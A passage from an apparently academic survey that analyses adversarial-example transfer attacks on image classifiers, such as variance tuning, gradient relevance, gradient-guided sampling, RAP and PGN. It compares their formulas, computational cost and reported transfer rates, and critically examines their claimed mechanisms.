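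*The Ultimate Combo* (2023) proves in general that averaging over Gaussian noise limits how fast the gradient can change from point to point, and that wider noise lowers the limit. The proof extends to other smooth noise distributions. In the example, the fastest rate of change falls from 200 to about 9. The theorem explains why averaged gradients are more consistent across steps, but it covers only the surrogate. Experiments are needed to determine whether other networks share the direction that remains after averaging.

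An attack also has to estimate the average from random points. With 20 points from x ± 0.3, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.6, so its sign would still be wrong roughly a quarter of the time. Momentum can help because after ten steps its running total pools 200 samples, which lowers the standard error to 0.5 and the share of wrong signs to about 2%.

### Variance tuning

Wang and He added this kind of averaging to MI-FGSM in 2021, in a slightly roundabout way. They define the "gradient variance" of an image as

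V(x) = (1/N) · Σ ∇J(x + rᵢ) − ∇J(x)

Each rᵢ shifts every pixel value independently by a random amount drawn uniformly from −βε to βε. V(x) is the average gradient in the neighbourhood minus the gradient at the centre, so it is not a variance in the statistical sense. The standard settings are N = 20 and β = 1.5, and this β allows shifts of up to 24 grey levels.

The attack, VMI-FGSM, computes the gradient at the current image and adds the V from the previous step. It then normalises the result and adds it to the momentum total:

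gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + (∇J(xₜ) + V(xₜ₋₁)) / ‖∇J(xₜ) + V(xₜ₋₁)‖₁

The image moves by the sign of this total, as in MI-FGSM. The attack also samples 20 points around xₜ to compute the V for the next step. The first step has no earlier V, so VMI-FGSM starts with an ordinary MI-FGSM step. VNI-FGSM instead computes the current gradient at NI-FGSM's lookahead point.

The "neighbourhood" is large compared with the attack's own perturbation. Uniform noise of up to 24 grey levels has a root mean square size of 13.9, while a finished MI-FGSM perturbation measures about 11.5. The sampled points are therefore further from the current image than the finished adversarial image is from the clean one. Because each sample shifts 268,203 values independently, practically none land closer. Many sampled points lie outside the permitted range, which does no harm because the attack uses only their gradients.

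### What happens to the centre gradient

Write cₜ for the gradient at xₜ and mₜ for the neighbourhood average there. If the attack used the V of the current image, the centre gradient would cancel:

cₜ + V(xₜ) = cₜ + mₜ − cₜ = mₜ

That would be plain averaging with momentum. VMI-FGSM uses the previous image's V, so the centre gradient does not cancel:

cₜ + V(xₜ₋₁) = mₜ₋₁ + (cₜ − cₜ₋₁)

Each step therefore adds the previous step's neighbourhood average, corrected by the change in the gradient at the centre since then. The correction would make sense if the gradient changed slowly, but if successive gradients are nearly unrelated, it mostly brings back the noise of two single-point gradients.

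Momentum then removes most of that noise. With μ = 1, and ignoring the normalisation, each cₜ enters the total at one step and leaves it at the next:

gₜ₊₁ = m₀ + m₁ + … + mₜ₋₁ + cₜ

At the tenth step, the total consists of nine neighbourhood averages and one single-point gradient. VMI-FGSM is then nearly the same as MI-FGSM run on neighbourhood averages, one step late. The earlier single-point gradients do not cancel exactly, because normalisation divides each step by a different number.

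To estimate roughly how much noise each method leaves, suppose every gradient is the same shared direction plus independent noise with a variance of 1. After ten steps, all three methods have added up ten units of the shared direction, and the variance of the total noise is 10 for MI-FGSM, 1.45 for VMI-FGSM and 0.5 for plain averaging over 20 points per step. On these assumptions, variance tuning removes most of the noise, but plain averaging removes more with slightly less computation.

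### The link to stochastic gradient descent

Wang and He took the idea from the training of neural networks. Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient over a whole training set from a few random examples, which makes the estimate noisy and slows convergence. Variance reduction methods correct it with stored information. One of them, SVRG, keeps an earlier set of parameters w̃ along with the full gradient ∇F(w̃). For a random example i, it then uses

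∇fᵢ(w) − ∇fᵢ(w̃) + ∇F(w̃)

This has the same form as cₜ − cₜ₋₁ + mₜ₋₁. In SVRG, the example is random, so the errors average out to zero, and the first two terms nearly cancel when w is close to w̃. In an attack, the centre gradient is not random, since the same image and surrogate always give the same gradient, and successive centre gradients seem too different to cancel.

Wang and He list three differences from the training methods. They want adversarial examples that transfer, whereas the training methods are meant to speed up convergence. Their V compares points around the input, while the training methods deal with variation across the training set. They also say that variance tuning is more general because it can improve both MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM, although that seems more like a selling point than a difference in mechanism. Because the attack differs so much from the training methods,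 the analogy explains where the formula came from better than it explains why the formula works.

### Results and cost

Wang and He used the standard set-up with ε = 16 and ten steps. These are the transfer rates from Inception-v3:

| Victim | MI-FGSM | VMI-FGSM | NI-FGSM | VNI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 43.6% | 71.7% | 51.7% | 76.5% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 42.4% | 68.1% | 50.3% | 74.9% |
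| ResNet-101 | 35.7% | 60.2% | 41.3% | 66.0% |
| Hardened Inception-v3, first version | 13.1% | 32.8% | 13.5% | 35.0% |
| Hardened Inception-v3, second version | 12.8% | 31.2% | 13.2% | 32.8% |
| Hardened Inception-ResNet-v2 | 6.2% | 17.5% | 6.0% | 18.8% |

Variance tuning added about 25 points on the ordinary victims, roughly as much as momentum had added to I-FGSM. It also more than doubled the rates on the hardened victims, where lookahead alone gained nothing. Larger perturbations cannot explain this, because Zhu and colleagues found nearly the same average pixel change for five attacks, including VMI-FGSM and VNI-FGSM.

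The gain from variance tuning depends on what other techniques the attack uses. When Wang and He combined the attacks with three kinds of input augmentation, MI-FGSM reached 85.4% on Inception-v4, and variance tuning raised this only to 88.6%. The gain on the first hardened victim was still large, from 64.1% to 78.6%. One of the augmentations averages gradients over five differently scaled copies of the image, so it probably has some of the same effect as variance tuning. Augmented MI-FGSM also needs less computation than VMI-FGSM without augmentation, at about 50 gradients per image, and did better on Inception-v4.

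Wang and He also varied the sampling radius and the number of samples, N. A radius of only 0.2ε, or 3.2 grey levels, already improved transfer considerably, which fits the idea that the surrogate's gradient contains very fine-grained noise. Success on ordinary victims peaked at 1.5ε, while success on hardened victims was still rising at that radius, so they chose 1.5ε as a compromise. Success rose clearly as N went from 0 to 20 and only slowly after that.

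These gains require about 210 gradients per image, compared with ten for MI-FGSM. The last 20 only compute a V that no later step uses, so an implementation could skip them and stop at 190. The slowdown in practice is somewhat smaller. In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) measured 43.5 images per second for MI-FGSM and 4.7 for VMI-FGSM on a ResNet-50. On a vision transformer, the speeds were 27.0 and 1.8.

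### Sampling along the attack's path

Random noise spreads the samples over every possible direction, most of which the attack will never take. The 2021 paper on enhanced momentum by Wang and colleagues, which also introduced PI-FGSM, samples along a single line instead. Its EMI-FGSM attack computes gradients at 11 points

xₜ + cᵢ · ḡₜ₋₁

where ḡₜ₋₁ is the average gradient from the previous step and the coefficients cᵢ are evenly spaced from −7 to 7. The mean of the 11 gradients then goes into the momentum total. As with PI-FGSM's lookahead, the length of this line depends on how steep the surrogate's loss is.

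Adversarial examples made with EMI-FGSM on Inception-v3 fooled Inception-v4 72.7% of the time, about the same as VMI-FGSM, using 110 gradients instead of 210. EMI-FGSM did much worse on the first hardened Inception-v3, with a success rate of 20.3% compared with 32.8% for VMI-FGSM. Another table in the same paper lists 74.4% for what appears to be the same attack on Inception-v4, so differences of a point or two between attacks probably mean little.

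Wang and colleagues tried two other ways of choosing the points. Sampling along the accumulated total did considerably worse than sampling along the last gradient, which is consistent with PI-FGSM's advantage over NI-FGSM. Random sampling did considerably worse on ordinary victims but slightly better on hardened ones, which they suggest is because noisy points look more like the adversarial images used to train hardened networks. However, their random points were at most one step, or 1.6 grey levels, from the current image. Wang and He found that random sampling works best on ordinary victims at a radius 15 times as large, so the radius tested was too small for a fair comparison.

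The gradient at the start of a step may be a poor guide to the rest of it. But in *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples via Direction Tuning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that MI-FGSM and NI-FGSM transferred worse with more and smaller steps. Their direction tuning attack (DTA) therefore uses small steps only to collect gradients. From the current image, it takes ten inner steps of 0.16 grey levels, computing each gradient at a lookahead point. It then returns to the starting image, adds the mean of the ten gradients to the momentum total and takes one full step of 1.6 grey levels.

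They support this with a theorem that the gap between the slope at the current image and the steepest rise available within one step never shrinks as the step gets longer. This is true almost by definition, because a larger region cannot have a lower maximum, and it does not bear on transfer.

Their measurements are more useful. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the victim, they compared each attack's update direction with the victim's own gradient. DTA's updates were closer to that gradient than those of I-FGSM and its momentum variants, and adding variance tuning to DTA brought them closer still. This is the most direct support for the averaging account in these papers, because averaging moved the update towards a direction that another network shares, but it covers only one pair of networks.

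With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the average transfer rates on five ordinary victims were:

| Attack | Gradients per image | Average transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 70.5% |
| NI-FGSM | 10 | 75.7% |
| VMI-FGSM | about 210 | 84.5% |
| DTA | 100 | 87.7% |
| VNI-FGSM | about 210 | 87.9% |
| DTA with variance tuning | about 2,000 | 93.3% |

DTA beat VMI-FGSM with half as many gradients, but like EMI-FGSM it was weak against hardened networks. On the hardened Inception-ResNet-v2, its success rate was only 19.9%, compared with 28.4% for VMI-FGSM and 16.1% for MI-FGSM. Sampling close to the path seems to be efficient against ordinary networks, while hardened ones seem to need wide random sampling.

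### Weighting the average

Zhu and colleagues object that VMI-FGSM corrects the current gradient with information from the previous step, which may no longer describe the loss around the current image. Their gradient relevance attack, GRA, samples around the current image instead. It measures the cosine similarity s between the centre gradient c and the neighbourhood average m, and then uses

s · c + (1 − s) · m

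The centre gradient c gets most of the weight when it agrees with the average m, since it then needs little correction. When they disagree, the attack relies on the average, which uses 20 points instead of one. The weights make little difference at either extreme, because c and m point the same way when s is close to 1, and the formula reduces to plain averaging when s is close to 0.

GRA also shortens the step for pixels that keep changing direction. Each time a pixel's accumulated momentum changes sign, the attack multiplies that pixel's step size by 0.94. After three sign changes, its step is 17% smaller than at the start.

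With adversarial examples crafted on Inception-v3, GRA fooled Inception-v4 on 87.1% of images, compared with 71.7% for VMI-FGSM and 76.5% for VNI-FGSM. On the first hardened Inception-v3 it reached 58.8%, against 35.0% for VNI-FGSM. Even with five samples per step, or about 60 gradients per image, it reached 78.1% on Inception-v4. A version that computes a separate similarity for each sampled point did slightly worse on average.

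It is unclear whether GRA's advantage comes from its weighting. GRA samples within 3.5ε, or 56 grey levels, while the variance-tuning attacks in the comparison kept their usual 1.5ε. Zhu and colleagues found that GRA did best at 3.5ε on all seven networks, and they argue that the weighting makes such a wide radius usable. Plain averaging at the same radius would test this, but their paper doesn't report that experiment. Wang and He had already found that success against hardened models rose with the radius, so wider sampling could account for a good part of GRA's advantage on those models.

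### Averaging over shifted copies

*Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Spatial Momentum* (Wang, Yan and Wei, 2022) produces nearby images by moving the content slightly instead of adding noise. Its attack, SMI-FGSM, pads each of 12 copies of the image by a random amount, shrinks them back to the original size, and averages their gradients. A pixel's averaged gradient therefore draws on the pixels around it. The version that also includes ordinary momentum across steps is called SM²I-FGSM.

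The experiment is useful because it separates averaging from momentum. These are the transfer rates from Inception-v3 to Inception-ResNet-v2:

| | Without momentum | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient per step | 21.9% | 47.9% |
| Average over 12 copies | 53.8% | 76.1% |

Averaging alone did slightly better than momentum alone but used 12 times as many gradients. Combining the two did much better than either. The gain from averaging alone may be partly because a steadier direction also produces a larger perturbation.

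Wang, Yan and Wei also report that SMI-FGSM's gradients are more similar from one step to the next than I-FGSM's. This is better evidence than the corresponding measurement for momentum, because successive averages have no gradients in common. The extra similarity must come from a component of the gradient that persists as the image changes. That component might still be specific to the surrogate, so the measurement supports only half of the averaging account.

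Random padding and resizing is also a standard input augmentation, and the other attacks in this comparison did not use it. VMI-FGSM scored 66.7% on the same victim model, 9.4 points behind SM²I-FGSM. When all the attacks used the same three augmentations, the gap narrowed to 4.3 points (82.6% for VMI-FGSM and 86.9% for SM²I-FGSM). Some of the apparent benefit of "spatial momentum" therefore comes from augmentation.

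### Gradient-guided sampling

Niu and colleagues argue that earlier attacks favoured one of two goals at the expense of the other. Momentum attacks favour "exploitation", meaning a high loss on the surrogate, and end on narrow peaks. Attacks that average random samples favour "exploration" and end in broader regions, where the examples transfer better but the loss is lower. Niu and colleagues attribute the lower loss to the random samples, whose gradients do not consistently point uphill.

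Their remedy, gradient-guided sampling or GGS, chooses the 20 points of each step one after another:

x̂ᵢ = xₜ + |p| · sign(g̃ᵢ₋₁)

Here p is fresh uniform noise of up to 2ε, or 32 grey levels, and g̃ᵢ₋₁ is the gradient at the previous sample. The noise sets how far each pixel value moves, and the previous gradient determines whether it moves up or down, except in the first sample, where the signs are random. The attack then averages the 20 gradients and continues like MI-FGSM, using 200 gradients per image in total.

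The experiment compared three versions of the method, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and eight other networks as victims. The mean transfer rate was 63.7% with random signs, which is plain averaging, and this was already above VMI-FGSM's 48.1% on the same victims. The rate fell to 58.8% with signs from the running sum of the step's earlier gradients, and rose to 79.9% with signs from the previous gradient alone. The running sum soon settles on one set of signs, so later samples all lie on the same side of the image and have similar gradients. Averaging similar gradients cancels little noise, which would explain why the running-sum version did worst.

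Noise cancellation does not so easily explain why GGS beat random sampling by 16 points, because GGS's samples are not centred on the current image. The average shift is 16 grey levels per pixel value, as large as the perturbation limit, and after the first sample every shift follows the sign of a loss gradient. GGS is therefore partly a very long lookahead, and it computes most of its gradients at images that may already fool the surrogate. Niu and colleagues did not test the lookahead separately from the averaging, which they could have done, for example, by sampling randomly around a point equally far ahead.

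They support the claim of balance with plots of the loss around 32 adversarial images. GGS reached a higher loss than random sampling, and the loss around its images was about as flat. Its success rate on the surrogate was also higher, at 99.3% compared with 97.3% for random sampling, which is consistent with the claim. These results show that GGS achieves both goals, but they don't show that the balance between them is why its images transfer.

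GGS had the highest average success rate with each of three surrogates. With ResNet-50, it averaged 82.1% over nine networks, including the surrogate itself, compared with 73.4% for GRA and 53.8% for VMI-FGSM. With a vision transformer as the surrogate, GGS averaged 83.3%, GRA 72.2% and VMI-FGSM 59.0%. But in a separate test with ten random seeds and Inception-v3 as the surrogate, neighbourhood conditional sampling did slightly better than GGS, at 70.4% against 69.6%. Against DiffPure, a defence that uses an image-generating diffusion model to clean the input before classification, GGS succeeded 42.1% of the time and GRA 46.2%.

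### Gains over the same baseline

Five of these papers used Inception-v3 as the surrogate, with ε = 16 and ten steps, and tested the attacks on Inception-ResNet-v2 and its hardened version. In the table, the first number in each pair is MI-FGSM's transfer rate in the same set-up. For GRA, that rate comes from Wang and He, whose variance-tuning results Zhu and colleagues reproduce exactly.

| Attack | Gradients per image | Ordinary version | Hardened version |
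|---|---|---|---|
| VMI-FGSM | about 210 | 42.4% → 68.1% | 6.2% → 17.5% |
| EMI-FGSM | 110 | 42.0% → 69.9% | 6.5% → 10.9% |
| GRA | about 210 | 42.4% → 85.5% | 6.2% → 39.8% |
| SM²I-FGSM | 120 | 47.9% → 76.1% | 18.7% → 48.0% |
| GGS | 200 | 56.1% → 95.8% | 26.3% → 60.1% |

Every attack improved on MI-FGSM, but MI-FGSM's rate on the hardened victim ranges from 6.2% to 26.3%. The choice of images, the software and the victims' errors on clean images may contribute to that spread. The spread is as large as many of the gains, so GGS's 60.1% and GRA's 39.8% on this victim do not show which attack is stronger. The 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues tested many attacks in a single set-up. Several gradient-based attacks, including AI-FGTM, failed to beat VMI-FGSM, and the two that did best both search for flat regions of the loss.

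## The case for seeking flat maxima

A flat maximum is an image with a high loss whose neighbours also have a high loss. I-FGSM maximises only the loss of the image itself, so it may stop on a narrow peak. The width of the peak makes no difference on the surrogate, but a victim has a slightly different loss surface, and its peaks may lie a little to one side of the surrogate's. An image on a narrow peak may then have a low loss on the victim, while one on a wide peak still has a high loss.

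This argument becomes exact if we assume that the victim's loss at x equals the surrogate's loss at x + s, where the attacker knows only that the shift s changes no pixel value by more than ρ. The victim's loss at x is then at least the lowest surrogate loss within ρ of x, so raising that lowest value raises the loss guaranteed on every such victim. Real networks differ by more than a shift, and a wide peak in the surrogate's loss doesn't help if the victim's loss has no corresponding peak.

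*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to research on training. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber suggested in 1997 that networks which do well on new data may sit at flat minima of the training loss, where small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss. Jiang and colleagues later compared 40 measures meant to predict performance on new data, and one based on sharpness had the highest correlation. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) therefore trains a network by looking for parameters whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss. It moves the parameters a short way in a direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there and applies it to the original parameters.

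Flatness-seeking attacks apply the same idea to an image, but they look for a flat maximum of the loss instead of a flat minimum. The analogy with training is loose, because a trained network stays the same at test time and only the examples change. In a transfer attack, the victim may have a different architecture, so its loss surface may differ from the surrogate's by much more than a small shift.

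### Two peaks

Suppose an attack could end on either of two peaks in the surrogate's loss. The first has a height of 5 but falls to 1 within the search radius, and the second has a height of 4 but falls only to 3.5. In terms of the correct label's probability, the two peaks compare as follows:

| | Loss at the peak | Lowest loss nearby | Correct label's probability at the peak | Correct label's highest probability nearby |
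|---|---|---|---|---|
| First peak | 5 | 1 | 0.7% | 37% |
| Second peak | 4 | 3.5 | 1.8% | 3.0% |

Plain gradient ascent favours the first peak because it is higher, while a worst-case rule favours the second because the lowest loss near it is higher. Both peaks almost certainly fool the surrogate, so the first peak's extra height gains the attacker little. But on a victim with a shifted loss surface, the first peak could leave the correct label with a probability of 37%, which may well be the highest of any label.

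Neighbourhood averaging often picks the same peak as the worst-case rule. If the loss falls in a straight line from each peak to the edge of the search radius, the averages in one dimension are 3 and 3.75, so averaging also picks the second peak. The two rules disagree if the first peak is instead a broad plateau at 5 with a crack down to 1 that covers 5% of the neighbourhood. Averaging then picks the plateau, whose average is 4.8, while the worst-case rule still rejects it because its lowest value is 1. If victims' loss surfaces shift at random, the adversarial example would land in the crack on only about one victim in 20, so the worst-case rule would be too cautious.

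### Reverse adversarial perturbation

Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, made the worst-case rule into an attack called RAP. For an untargeted attack, the problem is

maximise over x the minimum over n of J(x + n), subject to |nᵢ| ≤ ρ for every pixel value i

where x also has to stay within the usual perturbation limit. Each step of the attack has an inner loop and an outer update. The inner loop starts from n = 0 and moves downhill several times:

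n ← n − a · sign(∇J(x + n))

This n is the "reverse" perturbation, because it works against the attack by making the surrogate more confident of the correct label. The outer update then computes the gradient at x + n but uses it to move x:

x ← x + α · sign(∇J(x + n))

The attack clips x to the permitted range, discards n and starts again. The outer update can also include momentum or input augmentation.

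Qin and colleagues used 400 outer steps with α = 2 and usually set ρ to 16, with a = 2. With these settings, the inner loop takes eight steps and each outer step needs nine gradients, for a total of 3,600 per image.

Because ρ and the perturbation limit ε are both 16, the clean image always lies within the search radius of the adversarial one. No adversarial image can therefore have a worst-case loss above the loss of the clean image, and an inner loop that found the true minimum could undo the attack. RAP can work only because its eight sign steps do not find that minimum. Its results show that it helps to make an image withstand a moderately strong counterattack, which is a weaker property than having a high loss everywhere within 16 grey levels.

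### Late start and results

RAP is slow to get going. Qin and colleagues added it to MI-FGSM with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the victim, and recorded the transfer rate as the attack progressed:

| Outer steps | MI-FGSM | With RAP | With late-start RAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.2% | 26.2% | 53.2% |
| 100 | 50.7% | 58.7% | 50.7% |
| 200 | 51.0% | 68.9% | 64.3% |
| 300 | 50.6% | 73.4% | 73.6% |
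| 400 | 50.3% | 75.9% | 77.4% |

After ten steps, RAP had halved the transfer rate. Qin and colleagues suggest that the image barely fools the surrogate this early, so searching for a flat region is not yet useful. Their late-start version runs the ordinary attack for 100 steps before starting the inner loop. This reduces the total to 2,800 gradient computations and usually gives a slightly higher final transfer rate.

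MI-FGSM did not improve with the extra steps, so the number of steps cannot explain RAP's advantage. I-FGSM's success rate rose from 25.9% at ten steps to 35.5% at 100, then stayed about the same. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that I-FGSM overfits more the longer it runs, although the decline Dong and colleagues reported was between one and ten steps.

The benefit of searching for flat regions depends a good deal on the surrogate. Late-start RAP raised I-FGSM's success rate from 79.2% to 91.9% on DenseNet-121 and from 34.6% to 57.2% on Inception-v3 when the surrogate was ResNet-50. When the surrogate was VGG-16, it raised the rate by less than three points on each of the three victims.

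One of the paper's smaller experiments compares RAP's inner loop with averaging, using a similar number of gradient computations for each. The baseline, a targeted attack from ResNet-50 with momentum and two kinds of augmentation, succeeded on 10.9% of images against Inception-v3. Averaging over ten randomly resized and padded copies at each step raised this to only 11.2% with 4,000 gradient computations, while RAP without the late start reached 28.3% with 3,600. The difference was much smaller on DenseNet-121, where averaging reached 76.9% and RAP reached 78.2%.

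Qin and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-recognition service, with 500 adversarial images generated on ResNet-50. They counted an attack as successful if the chosen wrong label was among the ten labels returned. The attack succeeded on 342 images with late-start RAP and 232 without it. This is stronger evidence than a test on another ImageNet model would provide, because the attacker knew neither the service's architecture nor its training data. The scores depend somewhat on judgement, since Qin and colleagues matched Google's labels to ImageNet's by hand.

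RAP helped much less against some defences than others. With four networks as surrogates, it raised the success rate on the hardened Inception-ResNet-v2 from 50.9% to 72.3%. On a network with feature denoising, a defence that filters the network's internal features, the rate rose only from 44.1% to 44.4%. Qin and colleagues suggest that the filtering smooths the decision boundary, and that an ε of 16 may be too small against a network trained on perturbations of that size. When they raised ε to 20, RAP's gain grew to 2.4 points, which gives the second explanation some support.

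RAP's ability to find flat regions was tested by moving each adversarial image along 20 random directions and plotting the average change in the surrogate's loss. RAP's images had flatter curves than those of the ordinary attacks. But RAP searches for the worst direction, which random directions represent poorly. In an image with 268,203 values, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so a small move along it typically changes the loss about 500 times less than an equal move along the gradient. Averaging over directions cancels much of this small change and leaves mostly the effect of curvature. The plots therefore show that the surface is flat on average, but the loss may still fall steeply in some direction.

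### Penalising the gradient norm

Ge and colleagues measure flatness by the slope of the loss. They assume that an adversarial image transfers better if the gradient is small throughout its neighbourhood, and propose to maximise

J(x) − λ · max ‖∇J(x′)‖₂, where the maximum is over all x′ within ζ of x

The coefficient λ sets the weight of the penalty and cannot be too large, because flatness alone does not help an attacker. The clean image also lies in a flat region if the surrogate is confident about it. Niu and colleagues likewise warn that a flat maximum must still be a maximum.

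Finding the steepest point in the neighbourhood would take too much computation, so Ge and colleagues sample a random x′ there at each step. In a first test with Inception-v3 as the source model, the penalty raised the average success rate by 5.3 points for I-FGSM and 7.2 for MI-FGSM. To simplify further, they replace the loss at x with the loss at x′, which gives J(x′) − λ‖∇J(x′)‖₂.

Maximising this requires the gradient of a gradient's length. Write g for the gradient at x′ and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the image moves. The gradient of the whole expression is

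g − λ · H · g / ‖g‖₂

For a 299 by 299 colour image, H has about 72 billion entries, but the attack needs only its product with one direction. Let v = −g / ‖g‖₂, which points straight downhill. The product Hv is the rate at which the gradient changes along v, so a short step of length α gives an estimate:

Hv ≈ [∇J(x′ + αv) − g] / α

This is a finite-difference approximation. Substituting it into the expression above turns the whole calculation into a weighted sum of two ordinary gradients:

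(1 − δ) · g + δ · ∇J(x′ + αv), where δ = λ/α

The first gradient comes from a random neighbour and the second from a point slightly downhill of it. Success rates peaked at δ = 0.5, which averages the two gradients. The full attack, penalising gradient norm (PGN), averages this weighted sum over 20 neighbours and adds the result to MI-FGSM's momentum total. It uses 40 gradients per step and 400 per image.

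PGN is more closely related to RAP than it appears from the derivation. For a short step, J(x′ + αv) ≈ J(x′) − α‖g‖₂, so raising the loss slightly downhill, as RAP does, has nearly the same effect as raising the original loss while penalising the gradient's length. With δ = 1, PGN would use only the downhill gradient.

The finite-difference approximation seems to reduce the attack's success rate only slightly. Ge and colleagues added the penalty to I-FGSM, which raised its success rate on Inception-v4 from 27.8% to 39.2% with exact second derivatives and to 37.9% with finite differences. For 1,000 images, the exact version took 470 seconds and used nearly five times the memory, compared with 96 seconds for finite differences and 52 for plain I-FGSM.

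### How much of PGN's gain comes from flatness?

PGN did better than RAP and the earlier attacks in Ge and colleagues' comparison. These are the transfer rates from Inception-v3, averaged over ten runs:

| Attack | Gradients per image | Inception-v4 | Inception-ResNet-v2 | ResNet-101 | Hardened Inception-v3 | Hardened Inception-ResNet-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 10 | 51.0% | 45.8% | 49.0% | 22.6% | 10.9% |
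| VMI-FGSM | about 210 | 74.8% | 69.9% | 65.5% | 41.6% | 25.0% |
| EMI-FGSM | 110 | 80.7% | 77.1% | 72.4% | 33.0% | 17.0% |
| RAP | about 3,000 | 84.5% | 79.3% | 76.5% | 56.9% | 31.9% |
| PGN | 400 | 90.6% | 89.5% | 81.2% | 64.6% | 45.3% |

PGN's lead was larger on vision transformers, whose architecture differs greatly from the surrogate's. It fooled a Swin transformer on 64.5% of images, compared with 50.2% for RAP and 22.2% for MI-FGSM.

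PGN was also faster than RAP, taking 29.85 seconds for a batch of ten images. RAP took 207.19 seconds, running 400 outer steps with eight inner steps each. That is 6.9 times as long, almost exactly in proportion to the number of gradients, which is 2,800 for late-start RAP and 400 for PGN. PGN saves time by computing fewer gradients, and the comparison does not show how the two would rank if both computed 400 gradients.

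An experiment by Ge and colleagues helps separate the effect of the flatness penalty from that of averaging over 20 neighbours. They shortened the finite-difference step from 1.6 grey levels to less than 0.003. The two gradients then come from practically the same point, and PGN becomes plain neighbourhood averaging with momentum. This version still fooled Inception-v4 on 85.3% of images, compared with 91.6% for normal PGN in the same experiment. MI-FGSM's rate was 51.0%, so averaging accounts for about 34 of the 41 points PGN gains over MI-FGSM, and the penalty for about six.

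The second experiment added the penalty to existing attacks, without the random neighbours, by averaging each gradient with one taken slightly downhill. On Inception-v4, the success rate rose from 50.8% to 56.4% for MI-FGSM, from 75.2% to 79.8% for VMI-FGSM and from 81.6% to 83.6% for EMI-FGSM. On the hardened Inception-ResNet-v2, it rose by only 0.1 points for MI-FGSM and 3 points for VMI-FGSM. Both experiments suggest that the explicit penalty contributes a modest part of PGN's advantage, and the second version doubles the number of gradient computations to gain a few points.

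Most of the rest probably comes from PGN's wide sampling radius of 3ε, or 48 grey levels, which is twice that of VMI-FGSM. At this radius, success had peaked on ordinary victims but was still rising on hardened ones. GRA's 87.1% on Inception-v4 was only slightly higher than the result for plain averaging. The set-ups differ, but this suggests that much of GRA's advantage over variance tuning comes from its wide radius rather than its weighting.

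The code probably divides the gradient by its mean absolute value, although the printed algorithm divides it by its L1 norm. Dividing by the L1 norm would make even the normal step negligible, as in NI-FGSM's lookahead, so shortening the step could hardly have made a difference of six points.

Ge and colleagues provide only limited direct evidence of flatness. They plotted the surrogate's loss along two random directions around two randomly chosen adversarial images, and PGN's images sat on wider and smoother peaks than those of other attacks. The appendix has plots for five images, but three of these were images for which PGN transferred and the other attacks failed. Like RAP's plots, these use random directions, which reveal little about the steepest one. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why flatness should improve transfer.

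Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) write in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* that an earlier attack, the gradient norm penalty (GNP), has the same objective as PGN. The version of PGN without random neighbours gives some idea of what such a penalty can achieve by itself. A training method by Zhao and colleagues, also called gradient norm penalty, penalises the gradient with respect to a network's parameters and was one of the methods on which PGN was based.

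### Different meanings of flatness

RAP and PGN use different measures of flatness, and Qiu and colleagues try to put such measures into one scheme. For a radius ξ, their worst-case measure is the largest value of |J(x′) − J(x)| among all x′ within ξ of x, and their average-case measure is its mean. These are "zeroth-order" measures because they use the loss itself. The "first-order" versions replace the two losses with their gradients. In every case, a lower value means a flatter surface. Six attacks fit into the scheme as follows:

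| | Loss (zeroth order) | Gradient (first order) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | RAP | GNP, PGN |
| Average case | FEM, APP | TPA |

FEM (flatness enhanced method) and APP (adversarial pixel perturbation) seek flat maxima by maximising the average loss over random neighbours. Other papers use the same averaging but justify it as noise reduction, so its success can't show which explanation is right.

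PGN doesn't fit neatly in the worst-case row. Its original objective contains a maximum, but the attack replaces that maximum with random samples, so it penalises something closer to the average slope. The scheme also measures how much the gradient changes, whereas PGN penalises the gradient's length. PGN would therefore penalise a steep but perfectly straight slope, which Qiu and colleagues' first-order measure would count as flat.

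Whether flatness is measured by the loss or its slope can matter. A measure based on the slope would detect the low but steep ripple in the earlier example, which one based on the loss would hardly register. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) argues that attacks can overfit the surrogate by finding regions that only appear flat, a problem it calls "deceptive flatness", and proposes an attack that addresses this through the gradient. Qiu and colleagues favour the loss because of a theoretical bound in which higher-order terms shrink quickly.

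Qiu and colleagues ran four attacks for 100 steps on 100 images, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the victim, and measured the cosine similarity between gradients at consecutive steps. After the success rates levelled off, it averaged 0.10 for RAP, 0.25 for PGN, 0.38 for FEM and 0.88 for TPA. They conclude that worst-case attacks keep jumping between steep points ("over-exploration"), while average-case attacks settle too early on mediocre plateaus ("over-exploitation").

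This draws a broad conclusion from one number. Other papers treat steady gradients as a strength, whereas here both high and low similarity count as faults. FEM's similarity is also much closer to PGN's than to TPA's, although FEM and TPA are both average-case methods. The measurement shows that the attacks behave differently, but not which level of similarity is best.

### Maximin expected flatness

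Qiu and colleagues' own attack, maximin expected flatness or MEF, combines the two approaches. It first looks for the worst place within a radius γ of the image, then judges that place by the average loss around it, within a radius ξ:

maximise over x the minimum over c of the average of J(x′), with c within γ of x and x′ within ξ of c

In the plateau example, the inner average smooths over a crack much narrower than ξ, so the plateau keeps most of its score, but a dip wider than ξ still lowers the score. This seems a sensible compromise if victims' surfaces shift by an unknown amount and narrow cracks are mostly quirks of the surrogate.

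The derivation is less convincing than the idea. Qiu and colleagues derive this objective from their flatness measure by assuming that the loss at c is about equal to the loss at the adversarial image and no lower than the loss at any point around c. The first assumption holds only if the region is already fairly flat. The second makes c a local maximum, but the attack is supposed to choose c because the loss around it is low.

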